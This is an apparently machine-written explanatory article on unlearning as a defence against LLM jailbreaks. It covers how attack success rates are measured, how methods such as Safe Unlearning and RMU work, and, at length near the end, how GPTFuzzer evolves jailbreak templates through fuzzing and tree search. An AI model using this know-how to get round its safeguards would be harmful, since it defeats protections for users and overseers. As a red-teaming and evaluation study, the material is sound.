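# Measuring jailbreak resistance in unlearned language models with attack success rates

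## Jailbreaks, unlearning and the attack success rate

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its original training text contains much that the developers do not want it to pass on, such as instructions for fraud or making weapons, so part of the further training teaches it to decline certain requests. Users soon found wordings, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Unlearning, one proposed remedy, changes the model so that the harmful answer itself becomes improbable or, in the more ambitious version, unavailable. To check whether the change worked, researchers send the model many harmful questions wrapped in jailbreaks and report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts that succeed.

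### Refusal training and jailbreak prompts

Training a model to refuse is still the most common way of preventing harmful output, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), which adds that such refusals can be shallow and brittle. The basic technique is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, write or generate the reply they want for each, and adjust the model's weights θ to lower the loss

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

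where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired reply, and π_θ is the probability that the model gives that token after everything before it. A lower loss means that the desired reply has become more probable. If the desired reply to every harmful question is a refusal, the model learns to refuse. It takes few examples: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, from earlier experiments, that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs often yields safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The rest of the set has to show the model answering harmless requests, or it starts to decline those too. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a nearly even mixture, with 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts paired with helpful replies.

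This training teaches the model to judge the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this older approach as a binary decision about the intent behind the input. The newer method, introduced with GPT-5, scores the safety of the output instead. A model that decides based on the input is vulnerable because the user controls the input.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines terms that much of the literature uses. A harmful question is a plain request, such as one for help building a phishing website. A jailbreak template is a reusable text, often describing a fictional scenario, with a slot for any question. Inserting a question into the slot produces a jailbreak prompt. Because the template does not depend on the question, ten templates and a hundred questions give a thousand test prompts with almost no extra work, which explains much of the method's popularity.

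The templates can make a large difference to the attack success rate. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only on harmless dialogues, then asked it 100 harmful questions. The model gave unsafe replies 25% of the time when the questions were asked directly and 67.8% of the time when they were put inside ten hand-written templates. Refusal training on 100 other harmful questions lowered these rates only to 17% and 54.3%. The same training helped Mistral-7B much more against the templates, lowering the rate from 74.2% to 27.3%, but an automated attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

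Zhang and colleagues explain the gap using hidden states, the vectors in which a model represents text internally. In their two-dimensional plot, plain harmful questions sat close together, but putting the questions inside a template moved them to a new cluster, a different one for each template. A model that had learned to recognise the first cluster therefore did not recognise the others. The harmful replies stayed together whatever the question. Such a plot is suggestive at best, since the projection distorts distances, but the account fits the attack figures. It is also the argument for unlearning, which is that a defence should act on the answer because there are far more ways to ask for bomb-making instructions than to give them.

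Better refusal training might close some of the gap. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models and found that the choice of method changes how the model computes a refusal. No method met all their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

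### Two things called unlearning

The term "unlearning" comes from privacy research, where someone may ask a company to delete their data after it has already trained a model on it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal outcome in that setting as a model that behaves as closely as possible like one trained from scratch on the same data minus the part to forget. Safety work mostly lacks this reference point. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that a developer can remove a particular paper from a training set but not a general ability, such as knowing how to make a toxic molecule, because the model assembles that ability from patterns spread over many documents.

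Safety researchers have used "unlearning" for two different projects. One tries to suppress harmful replies of every kind. Zhang and colleagues take this approach, defining "harmful knowledge" broadly enough to cover both a racist joke and the steps for making a bomb. Their forget set consists of harmful questions, each with a harmful reply and a refusal, and training lowers the probability of the harmful replies. Their retain set consists of harmless questions with helpful replies, on which training should leave behaviour unchanged. Later work in this line includes *JPU* (2026), which uses attack success rate to compare its own defence with three earlier unlearning methods, Eraser, Safe Unlearning and CKU.

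The other project aims to remove a body of hazardous knowledge, such as the parts of virology or cybersecurity that would help someone build a weapon. Its standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Unlearning succeeds if the model answers fewer of the questions correctly. The training data also differ. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses research papers and documents from the hazardous field as the forget set and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set, and neither set contains harmful requests or refusals.

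"Jailbreak success" therefore means different things in the two literatures. When *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) attacks models that have unlearned WMDP material, it counts a success when the model gives the correct answer's letter a higher probability than the other three. A model that guesses at random would succeed on a quarter of the questions, so the floor is roughly 25%. When success means a harmful reply, the floor is zero. An attack success rate of 26% would therefore be an excellent result for a model on the multiple-choice measure but a poor one on the harmful-reply measure. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on the other, since writing persuasive hate speech requires no knowledge of virology.

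Li and colleagues make the strongest claim for unlearning, that even a jailbroken model cannot help a malicious user if it lacks the knowledge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) similarly contrasts refusal training, which leaves the ability in place and teaches the model to use it depending on how legitimate a request looks, with unlearning, which aims to remove the ability for every user. The claim depends on the knowledge really being gone, and the literature is much less confident that it is. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant only to suppress it in the output, and they note mounting evidence that many of the first group behave like the second in practice. They class representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method most closely associated with WMDP, as a suppression method. Barez, Fu and colleagues warn in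 *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that even after real removal, a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts it has kept.

An "unlearned model" is best understood as a model that has been through unlearning training. Whether it has forgotten anything is an open question, which the attack success rate may or may not help answer.

### The attack success rate

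In its simplest form the rate is a fraction:

ASR = successful test cases ÷ all test cases

Suppose a test puts each of 100 harmful questions into each of 10 jailbreak templates, making 1,000 prompts, and the model replies once to each prompt. A judge scores each reply 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. If 30 of the 1,000 replies score 1, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. Many studies count questions instead of replies, or allow several attempts at each question, which can produce a very different ASR for the same model.

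The 3% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same prompts succeeded before unlearning. It could be an important drop from 70% or almost no change from 4%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the ASR as an estimate, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates what would happen to patients outside the trial. To say what the ASR estimates, one has to specify a threat model, which covers which replies really count as undesirable, what range of harmful requests is of interest, and under what conditions the attacker works. The judge imperfectly represents the first part, and the list of questions imperfectly represents the second. They add that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, which other researchers increasingly question. On this view, a rate belongs to a model together with a question list,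 a set of attacks and a judge, so "the model has an ASR of 3%" is an incomplete statement.

### What the attacker can see, and whether the attack adapts

The attacker's conditions vary mainly in two respects, the first of which is access to the model. In their *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) call access white-box when the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can compute how each small change to a prompt would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, as an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does. In intermediate cases, the attacker may know the model's architecture or have the weights from before the final fine-tuning. An attacker with black-box access can also develop an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers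 to the target.

Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the model under test. A fixed suite is a set of prompts written without querying that model, such as Zhang and colleagues' ten hand-written templates. An adaptive attack uses the model's replies or internals to improve its prompts. Among the adaptive attacks in their study, GCG uses the model's gradients and so needs white-box access, while PAIR rewrites its prompts based on the replies and needs only black-box access.

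Whether an attack is black-box and whether it is adaptive are separate questions, though people easily confuse them. GPTFuzzer, for example, starts with human-written templates, alters them, tries the new versions on a target model and keeps those that work. It is black-box because it doesn't use the model's internals, but it still adapts to the model it is querying. If a researcher saves the resulting templates and later sends them to a different, unlearned model, the templates are a fixed suite. "We tested with GPTFuzzer" can describe either procedure, and the saved templates are a much easier test.

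### Four explanations of a low rate

Suppose an unlearned model has an attack success rate of 3%, and its predecessor had a rate of 70% on the same prompts. The judge gave nearly every reply a 0, but it gives that score to both refusals and nonsense, and a strict judge also gives it to fluent answers that lack the essential facts. At least four explanations fit the low rate, and more than one can be true of the same model.

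Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that unlearning may remove harmful knowledge. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, on harmful replies to questions that were not used in the unlearning. It was 1.74 for the refusal-trained Llama model, which means the text was highly predictable to the model, and about 589,000 after their own method, Safe Unlearning. However, a model can assign certain words a low probability and still contain the knowledge they convey. Some of the change also fell on stock openings such as "Here's a plan", which carry no dangerous information. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) adds to the doubt by finding that existing unlearning methods fail once the model is compressed to 4-bit precision. This compression rounds the model's weights and cannot add knowledge of a subject such as biology, so any knowledge that returns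 must have been in the model all along.

A second possibility is that the model has simply become better at refusing. Safe Unlearning includes a term that rewards refusals, and models trained with it typically refuse jailbreak prompts. Of 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, the Llama model refused 4% before the training and 29.6% after it. This increase suggests that the training strengthened a general tendency to refuse, which a cleverly worded prompt may still get around. Ordinary models that refuse a request do tend to have the answer. *SoSBench* (2025) asked models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in its harmful requests, and they typically indicated that they did.

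An attack success rate can be low because unlearning has damaged the model, since a model that can no longer write coherently cannot give a coherent harmful answer. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) tested several unlearning methods under a jailbreak, using questions about invented authors in place of harmful ones. It found that models treated with two common methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, kept suppressing the target answers while the quality of their language collapsed. The damage can also be limited to certain requests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models treated with a method called Circuit Breaker often answered harmful requests with gibberish, yet scored as well as before on a standard test of general knowledge. Whether that counts as a defect depends on what one wants from the model, but a good general score cannot rule out damage, so someone has to read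 the replies.

Finally, the test may have been weak. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT but failed on an updated one until they added some text at the beginning, after which it worked on both. A fixed suite containing only the original template would have scored the update as a complete success. Zhang and colleagues' results show the same problem on a larger scale. After Safe Unlearning, the hand-written templates succeeded 0.8% of the time on the Llama model and 1.7% on Mistral, while PAIR succeeded 15% and 26% of the time on the same held-out questions. Safe Unlearning's failures often involved open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article in support of a falsehood, where there is no compact set of facts to remove. A suite whose questions all ask for step-by-step instructions would miss that weakness even if its templates were good.

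## How unlearning methods try to remove harmful answers

Most unlearning methods train a model on the harmful answers it should stop giving, to make those answers less probable. This alone tends to damage the model, so the methods add terms to the training objective that preserve its other abilities, and often a term that rewards refusal.

### Gradient ascent and its side effects

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make a chosen reply more probable. Gradient ascent does the same calculation and moves the weights the other way. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused most plain harmful questions. Their method, also called Eraser, lowers

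L_harm = E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | T(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where x is a harmful question, y is a harmful reply and T adds random text before and after the question. The random text changes on every pass through the data and serves as a crude imitation of a jailbreak prompt. The 520 questions came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The replies came from a different model without safety training, because Lu and colleagues assumed that answers to the same question are similar enough for forgetting one to weaken the rest.

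This loss has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The updates to the weights also don't shrink as the reply becomes less probable, so training can keep lowering the loss long after the reply has become very unlikely. Training on this loss also damages related knowledge. When Lu and colleagues asked a model that had unlearned bomb-making about the uses of potassium nitrate, it mentioned medical and industrial applications in general terms and then gave a warning. The original model had listed nine uses.

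Eraser builds its retain set around this kind of damage. GPT-3.5 extracts the materials, tools and other entities named in the harmful replies, ten templates turn them into questions such as where one can find the item, and the original model answers. Training then penalises differences between the two models' word predictions on those answers. Another term does the same for the original model's refusals of the harmful questions. The full loss is

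L = max(0, γ + L_harm) + L_retain + L_refuse

with γ set to 2. Once L_harm falls to −2, the first term is zero and only the other two continue to change the model.

Gradient ascent alone lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks from 63.6 to 62.2, while the full method scored 63.8. The 1.4-point drop looks small compared with the potassium nitrate example, which suggests that such averages are a poor measure of lost specific knowledge.

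Lu and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the harmful replies with random tokens. Gradient ascent on this meaningless text still cut the success rate of AIM, a popular role-play template, from 19.6% to 5.4%, but the general score fell to 61.7. When they added the other two terms, the general score recovered and AIM's success rate returned to 19.0%, so most of the apparent defence had come from damage to the model. With real harmful replies, the full method reduced AIM's success rate to 0.6% with no loss in the general score, so the content of the replies did matter.

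### The three terms of Safe Unlearning

Safe Unlearning, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested most closely, uses a penalty that weakens as it takes effect. They present it as a small extension of negative preference optimization and not as their main contribution. Its loss is

L = a·L_harm + b·L_refuse + L_retain

L_harm = −E[ log σ(−β log r) ], with r = π_θ(y_h | x) ÷ π_ref(y_h | x)

L_refuse = −E[ log π_θ(y_s | x) ]

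L_retain = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here y_h is the harmful reply to a question, y_s is a refusal to answer the same question, and the last line covers harmless questions with helpful replies. The constants a and b weight the first two terms, π_ref is the model before unlearning, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The first term looks more complicated than it is. Substituting the definition of σ gives

L_harm = E[ log(1 + r^β) ]

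At the start, r is 1 because the two models are identical, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. As the harmful reply becomes less probable, r shrinks and the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. The gradient is scaled by r^β/(1 + r^β), so it shrinks too. With β = 1, this factor falls to about 2% of its initial value when a reply has become 100 times less probable. Training therefore concentrates on the harmful replies that are still likely, and is less likely to wreck the model.

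The penalty makes one reply unlikely but doesn't specify a replacement. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusal term, both of their models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition. The retain term protects ordinary conversation. Without it, the Llama model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4o, fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 67.4 to 66.3, so checking MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

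The training set had only 100 harmful questions and 1,000 ordinary dialogues. It contained no jailbreak prompts, so the later tests with jailbreak templates are more informative than they would be for a model trained on similar prompts.

### Disturbing internal representations

RMU and Circuit Breaker act on hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes its next word. RMU picks a layer and a random vector u. While the model processes harmful text, training moves the hidden state h at that layer towards a scaled copy of u. While it processes harmless text, training keeps h close to h₀, the hidden state of the original model:

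L_harm = E[ ‖h − c·u‖² ]

L_retain = E[ ‖h − h₀‖² ]

The constant c sets the size of the random target. Later layers then receive a vector unrelated to the text, which should leave them little usable information.

Circuit Breaker has no fixed target. It compares the new and old hidden states on harmful text and penalises their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

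L_harm = E[ max(0, cos(h, h₀)) ]

The penalty reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles. A retain term like RMU's keeps the representations of harmless text close to their original values. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither method includes a term for refusals, which probably explains why Circuit Breaker so often produces gibberish.

Both methods assume that harmful and harmless text are separable enough inside the model for training to disturb one without disturbing the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing the hidden state without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, although harmful and useful knowledge may share features.

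Some evidence suggests that the disturbance affects a whole subject. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on these questions before and after unlearning with RMU, which they initially called CUT. Both times, the models were about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, so unlearning also lowered accuracy on the more dangerous material.

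### Choosing which weights to change

Other methods try to limit the damage by changing only part of the network, mainly the feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Researchers believe these layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CKU, a method that first identifies the weights that matter for useful answers. It runs the model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with replies, and scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A large score means the weight strongly influences those replies. CKU then freezes the highest-scoring neurons and applies gradient ascent to the others, with a cap like Eraser's. Freezing 80% of the neurons gave the best safety result. Freezing randomly chosen neurons also made the model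 safer, but choosing them by score gave better safety and accuracy.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, start from a harmful output and work backwards. A classifier and the model itself rate a reply for harm. If the combined rating exceeds a threshold, SafeLLM finds the token that the feed-forward layers promoted most strongly and then the layers whose removal would most reduce that token's probability. It computes a change Δ to the weights of each selected layer by solving

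minimise ‖ΔK_h − E‖² subject to ‖ΔK_b‖ ≤ θ‖K_b‖

K_h contains the layer's inputs when the model produces the harmful token, and E is the change in output needed to suppress it. K_b contains inputs from harmless text, so θ limits how much the edit may disturb them. With θ at 0.5, the Vicuna model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, dropped from 66.6% to 45.8%.

Li, Wu and colleagues describe the forgetting as irreversible, which their experiments don't establish. They tested the edited models with more jailbreak prompts and measured the perplexity of harmful text, but didn't try to restore the knowledge by further training.

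JPU responds to a problem with earlier unlearning. Its developers examined a model treated with Eraser and compared the parameters active during successful jailbreaks with those active during plain harmful questions. The two sets barely overlapped in the middle layers and converged only in the later ones. The jailbreaks seemed to reach the harmful output through parameters that unlearning had left alone.

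JPU trains on jailbreaks that currently work against the model. The pool described in *JPU* starts with 200 templates and attack strategies. In each round, the method keeps the prompts that the model does not reliably refuse, makes variants of them, and traces which connections contribute most to the word "Sure" at the start of a reply. It then updates about 5% of the connections. The training objective has three terms, which reward refusals, move the hidden states towards those of safe replies, and preserve general ability. A fixed pool gave weaker protection, even when it contained all the attack types.

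No part of that loss directly lowers the probability of a harmful reply. JPU is a targeted form of refusal training, and the word "unlearning" in its name is little evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

### Why unlearning might hold across prompts and questions

The argument for unlearning as a jailbreak defence is that there are many ways to request harmful instructions but few ways to give them. If training makes the model unlikely to give the answer, the wording of the request should matter much less.

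The loss functions lower the probability of a reply given a particular prompt, but they don't guarantee that the effect carries over to prompts the model never saw in training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it largely did. Hand-written templates containing the 100 questions used for unlearning succeeded 65.4% of the time on the undefended Llama model and 0.1% of the time after Safe Unlearning. Eraser's random text also helped the effect carry over to new prompts; without it, AIM's success rate was 3.8% instead of 0.6%.

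Zhang and colleagues were more surprised by a second kind of carry-over, which they call the ripple effect. Models also became much less likely to answer harmful questions on subjects absent from the forget set. For instance, a model that had unlearned replies about theft might also lose its replies about bombs. Harmful replies to held-out questions became almost as improbable as those used in training, whose perplexity reached 1.7 million on the Llama model. They found similarly low attack success rates on held-out questions in three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

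Unlearning some harmful replies may also make a model less likely to give others, for two proposed reasons. First, harmful replies cluster together in the model's hidden states, apart from harmless ones, so making some less likely may affect their neighbours. Second, harmful replies share content. Using false identity papers was a step in a training reply about buying a gun and also appeared in a held-out reply about airport security, where its probability fell from 0.153 to less than one in a million. Words specific to held-out replies also became less likely. In a reply about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" dropped from 0.51 to about 0.00004.

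These figures show that the suppression spreads, but training could cause this without removing any facts if the model represents harmful replies as a group and learns to avoid the group. Other results from the same paper support this explanation. Stock openings became improbable before harmful instructions but not in an answer about Japanese business etiquette, where the probability of the opening word "Here" barely moved, from 0.934 to 0.928. Whether the model suppressed a phrase evidently depended on context. The model also gave detailed answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how cash machines work. That is good for users, but it means that the model retains much of the information needed for a harmful answer.

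If suppression depends on context, a prompt that changes how the model processes the context may bypass the suppression. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found something close to this in a small model trained on an artificial language, in which certain combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe. They compared refusal training, unlearning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. All three led the model to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, but jailbreak inputs produced activations similar to those of safe inputs. Unlearning had apparently taught the model to recognise unsafe requests, much as refusal training does.

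Jain and colleagues' result comes from an artificial language and may not hold for commercial chatbots. They checked their account where they could on Llama chat models, but these were the standard released versions, which had not gone through unlearning. Still, their result and the analysis behind JPU are both evidence against the strong version of the argument, that the prompt stops mattering once the answer has been removed. Zhang and colleagues' low attack success rates support a weaker version, that unlearning generalises across prompts considerably better than ordinary refusal training.

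### Harms with no single answer

The asymmetry also depends on the answer being narrow. Zhang and colleagues sampled two harmful replies to a request for pipe-bomb instructions and two to a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated. The bomb replies shared most of their materials and steps. The articles used different arguments and different supposed evidence, so making one improbable would do little to reduce the probability of the other. A model can invent new false arguments with the same skills it uses to write an honest essay.

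To look for other weaknesses, the researchers took 15 questions from each of the 16 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They used GCG to attack the Llama model that had undergone Safe Unlearning, then read the failures. Many involved harm that was implicit in the task, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, where the output may be discriminatory even though no sentence expresses dangerous knowledge. In other cases, the harm depended on purpose or policy. For example, the same instructions for building a chemical sprayer could help a gardener or a poisoner.

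Unlearning has no obvious target in these cases, because the model can't unlearn the sprayer instructions for the poisoner without also losing them for the gardener. The ripple effect is therefore likely to be strongest for procedural requests such as bomb-making.

### How much of the effect is refusal

Eraser and Safe Unlearning both explicitly reward refusal, so a low attack success rate does not by itself show that a model has forgotten harmful answers. Removing the refusal term from Eraser gives a rough estimate of its contribution. Without it, the AIM jailbreak succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the full method and 19.6% for the original model. Most of the improvement remained, but the model still had the refusal training it received before unlearning.

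CKU's training objective has no refusal term, but its evaluation still depends on refusals. Li, Shi and colleagues began with chat models that refused harmful requests, and they counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked certain refusal phrases, so a model that had forgotten everything harmful and replied with nonsense would score badly. CKU's low attack success rates mean that its models usually still refused.

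Zhang and colleagues' refusal-trained model is a better comparison because it used the same data and the same refusal and retain terms as Safe Unlearning, but not the penalty on harmful replies. It remained far more vulnerable to hand-written templates, so the penalty made a large difference.

Safe Unlearning's penalty on harmful replies may have improved resistance to jailbreaks partly by strengthening refusal. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so lowering those of harmful replies raises others, and the refusal term makes refusals likely to be among them. Refusal training alone barely changed how often the Llama model refused harmless but suspicious-looking questions, so the sharp rise after Safe Unlearning came almost entirely from adding the penalty. On Mistral, the penalty also improved resistance to jailbreaks but raised such refusals only from 5.6% to 7.2%.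 Greater reluctance to answer could therefore explain a good part of the Llama result, but it explains the Mistral result less convincingly.

With DPO, the two effects can be hard to separate. DPO trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful reply by a margin that depends on a setting, β. With a large β, a small gap between their probabilities is enough, and the Llama model could still easily predict harmful replies to held-out questions (perplexity 2.2). With a small β, perplexity rose to 855,000 and the attacks mostly failed, so Zhang and colleagues classed that version as unlearning. Lowering β also raised refusals of harmless questions from 8.8% to 35.6%.

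## How GPTFuzzer generates test prompts

Jailbreak templates take time and skill to write, and developers can train their models to resist the templates they know about. GPTFuzzer automates the writing with a technique borrowed from software testing. Researchers can use it to measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, but the attack success rate depends heavily on how they set up the search.

### From crashing programs to chat models

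Fuzzing, a technique that dates from 1990, means feeding a program large numbers of unusual or random inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. Many modern fuzzers keep a pool of inputs, called seeds, and create new inputs from those that have already produced useful results. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), GPTFuzzer's main inspiration, alters a seed, runs the program on the altered input and records which parts of the code it reaches. If the input reaches new code, AFL adds it to the pool, since further changes to it may reach more.

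This approach needs some changes to work on language models. A chat model doesn't crash when it answers a harmful question, so with black-box access the fuzzer has to judge from the reply alone whether the attack worked. Random changes to individual characters, which suit binary files, would also turn most templates into nonsense.

Yu and colleagues start with a pool of templates that people had written and shared online. In each round, GPTFuzzer selects one template, and a language model rewords it or combines it with another. GPTFuzzer inserts a harmful question into the new template and sends the resulting prompt to the model under test. A small language model then judges whether the reply is a success. In a check on held-out replies, its labels matched the researchers' own about 96% of the time. GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool if the reply is judged a success and discards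 it otherwise. It repeats these steps until the query budget runs out or it meets a stopping rule, such as the first success on a given question.

The original pool contained 77 templates. Yu and colleagues left out templates that fit only one question and condensed multi-turn conversations into single messages so that each attempt would take one query. GPTFuzzer therefore measures resistance to single messages, and a model that does well on the test could still be jailbroken over a longer conversation.

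### Choosing the next template

Some templates work far better than others, so choosing at random wastes queries. But a template that has failed a few times may only have been unlucky. A standard formula called the upper confidence bound (UCB) balances the two concerns by giving every template in the pool a score:

score = r̄ + c·√(2 ln N ÷ (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward, N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times GPTFuzzer has selected the template, and c is a constant. A template earns a reward when a new version of it succeeds. The reward is 1 or 0 if GPTFuzzer tries the new version on one question, or the share of questions on which it succeeds if GPTFuzzer tries 100. The second part of the formula, the exploration term, is large for templates that GPTFuzzer has rarely selected.

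The table compares two templates after 100 rounds, with c set to 1, the default for this formula in PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer.selection*. PandaGuard is a software library that includes its own version of GPTFuzzer.

| Template | Average reward | Times selected | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 40 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.10 | 4 | 1.36 | 1.46 |

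GPTFuzzer would select B, although A has been three times as successful, because four trials are too few to rule B out. If B still had an average of 0.10 after 30 selections, its score would be only 0.65 and GPTFuzzer would select A instead. With c at 0.2, A would score slightly higher even with B at only four trials, by 0.39 to 0.37.

Yu and colleagues worried that if one template succeeded early, UCB might keep selecting it and its descendants until the pool was full of variations on one idea. They replaced UCB with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2021) had already applied to software fuzzing in *AlphaFuzz*. The 77 seeds form the first level of a tree, and each successful new template becomes a branch of the template it came from. GPTFuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch that scores best on a formula much like UCB, until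 it reaches a template with no branches.

Two additions keep the pool varied. At each step, the search has a small chance of stopping early, which gives older templates another turn. Successes deep in the tree also earn less:

reward = max(R − αd, β)

R is the original reward and d is the length of the path that led to the selected template, counting the root. In *LLM-Fuzzer*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) set α to 0.1, β to 0.2 and the chance of stopping early to 10%. A new template that succeeds on 90 of 100 questions after a path of length 3 earns a reward of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

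The minimum reward β gives every successful template some reward, but it also hides large differences between templates. On the shortest possible path (d = 2), a template that succeeds on one question in 100 receives the same reward of 0.2 as one that succeeds on 40. PandaGuard instead multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with depth, which preserves the difference. Results attributed to GPTFuzzer in different papers may therefore come from somewhat different searches.

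The 2024 paper compared the selection methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting a question as a success if any of the five best templates worked on it. Random selection reached 56%, UCB 82% and the modified tree search 85%. An ordinary tree search reached only 78%, so the modified search's advantage came from the additions. Its lead over UCB was smaller than the standard deviation of its results between runs, which was 3.6 points. The gap between random selection and the other methods matters more for measurement, because a better search raised the attack success rate by more than 25 points with the same model, seeds, judge and budget.

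### What the 2023 rates counted

In the original experiments, Yu and colleagues took 100 harmful questions from two public datasets. They first combined every question with every seed and sent the resulting 7,700 prompts to three models. The human-written templates alone jailbroke Vicuna-7B and ChatGPT, with the best template succeeding on 99 of the 100 questions on each model. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much more resistant. The table gives its results before and after the search, which started from all 77 seeds.

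| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 7,700 human-written prompts | One prompt works | 1.2% |
| Best human-written template | It works on the question | 20% |
| Five best human-written templates | Any of the five works on the question | 47% |
| All 77 human-written templates | Any of the 77 works on the question | 54% |
| Separate search for each of the 46 remaining questions | The search succeeds within 500 queries | 93% |
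| One search across all 100 questions, best template | It works on the question | 60% |
| One search across all 100 questions, five best templates | Any of the five works on the question | 87% |

The first four rows describe the same 7,700 replies. An attacker who picks a human-written template and a question at random succeeds about once in 80 attempts, but one who tries all 77 templates gets an answer to more than half the questions.

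In the search across all 100 questions, GPTFuzzer tried each new template on every question. Each template therefore used 100 queries, and the budget of 50,000 covered about 500 new templates. The 60% is the success rate of the best template on the same questions used to find it. Some of that success is probably luck, because the template was selected as the best of about 500, so its success rate on new questions would probably be somewhat lower.

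The best-known result is the claim by Yu and colleagues that GPTFuzzer achieves a success rate of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2 models, even with poor seeds. The experiment used only seeds that had failed on every question for the model being attacked. On ChatGPT, the search produced a single template that worked on all 100 questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best single template worked on 53% of the questions. The rate passed 90% only when a question counted as a success if any of the five best templates worked on it, which gave 93%.

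Vicuna-7B had been the easiest of the three models to break with human-written templates, but it appeared to be the most resistant in this experiment, where the best template succeeded on only about 40% of the questions. This is probably because only one of the 77 seeds had failed completely on Vicuna, so the search had to start from that seed alone.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the templates transfer to other models. They ran one search against ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, with a budget of 80,000 queries, and kept a new template only if it worked on at least one question for each model. They then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions and on models that the search had not queried. At least one of the five worked on about 95% of the questions for PaLM 2, 90% for Claude 2, 80% for Llama-2-70B-Chat and just over 60% for GPT-4 and Bard. Because the search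 had used neither these questions nor these models, luck in choosing the templates explains much less of the result. The models are old, so the figures don't show how well the templates would work on current ones.

For the 2024 paper, Yu and colleagues made the task harder by choosing 100 questions on which all 77 seeds failed, both for Llama-2-7B-Chat and for a newer version of GPT-3.5. With up to 500 queries per question, the search succeeded on an average of 90 questions for Llama and 97 for GPT-3.5 over five runs. A successful template cost about five or six cents. The starting rate was 0% because of how they selected the questions, so the increase shows what the search adds on hard questions but not how vulnerable the models were overall.

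The new templates transferred well to most other models but poorly to Gemini 1.0. Yu and colleagues tentatively attribute the poor transfer to more extensive safety testing by Google. However, they did not run the search against Gemini itself, so another possible explanation is that Gemini had different weaknesses from the models used in the search.

### Three procedures with the same name

The same uncertainty affects tests of unlearned models, because later papers use the name "GPTFuzzer" for three different procedures.

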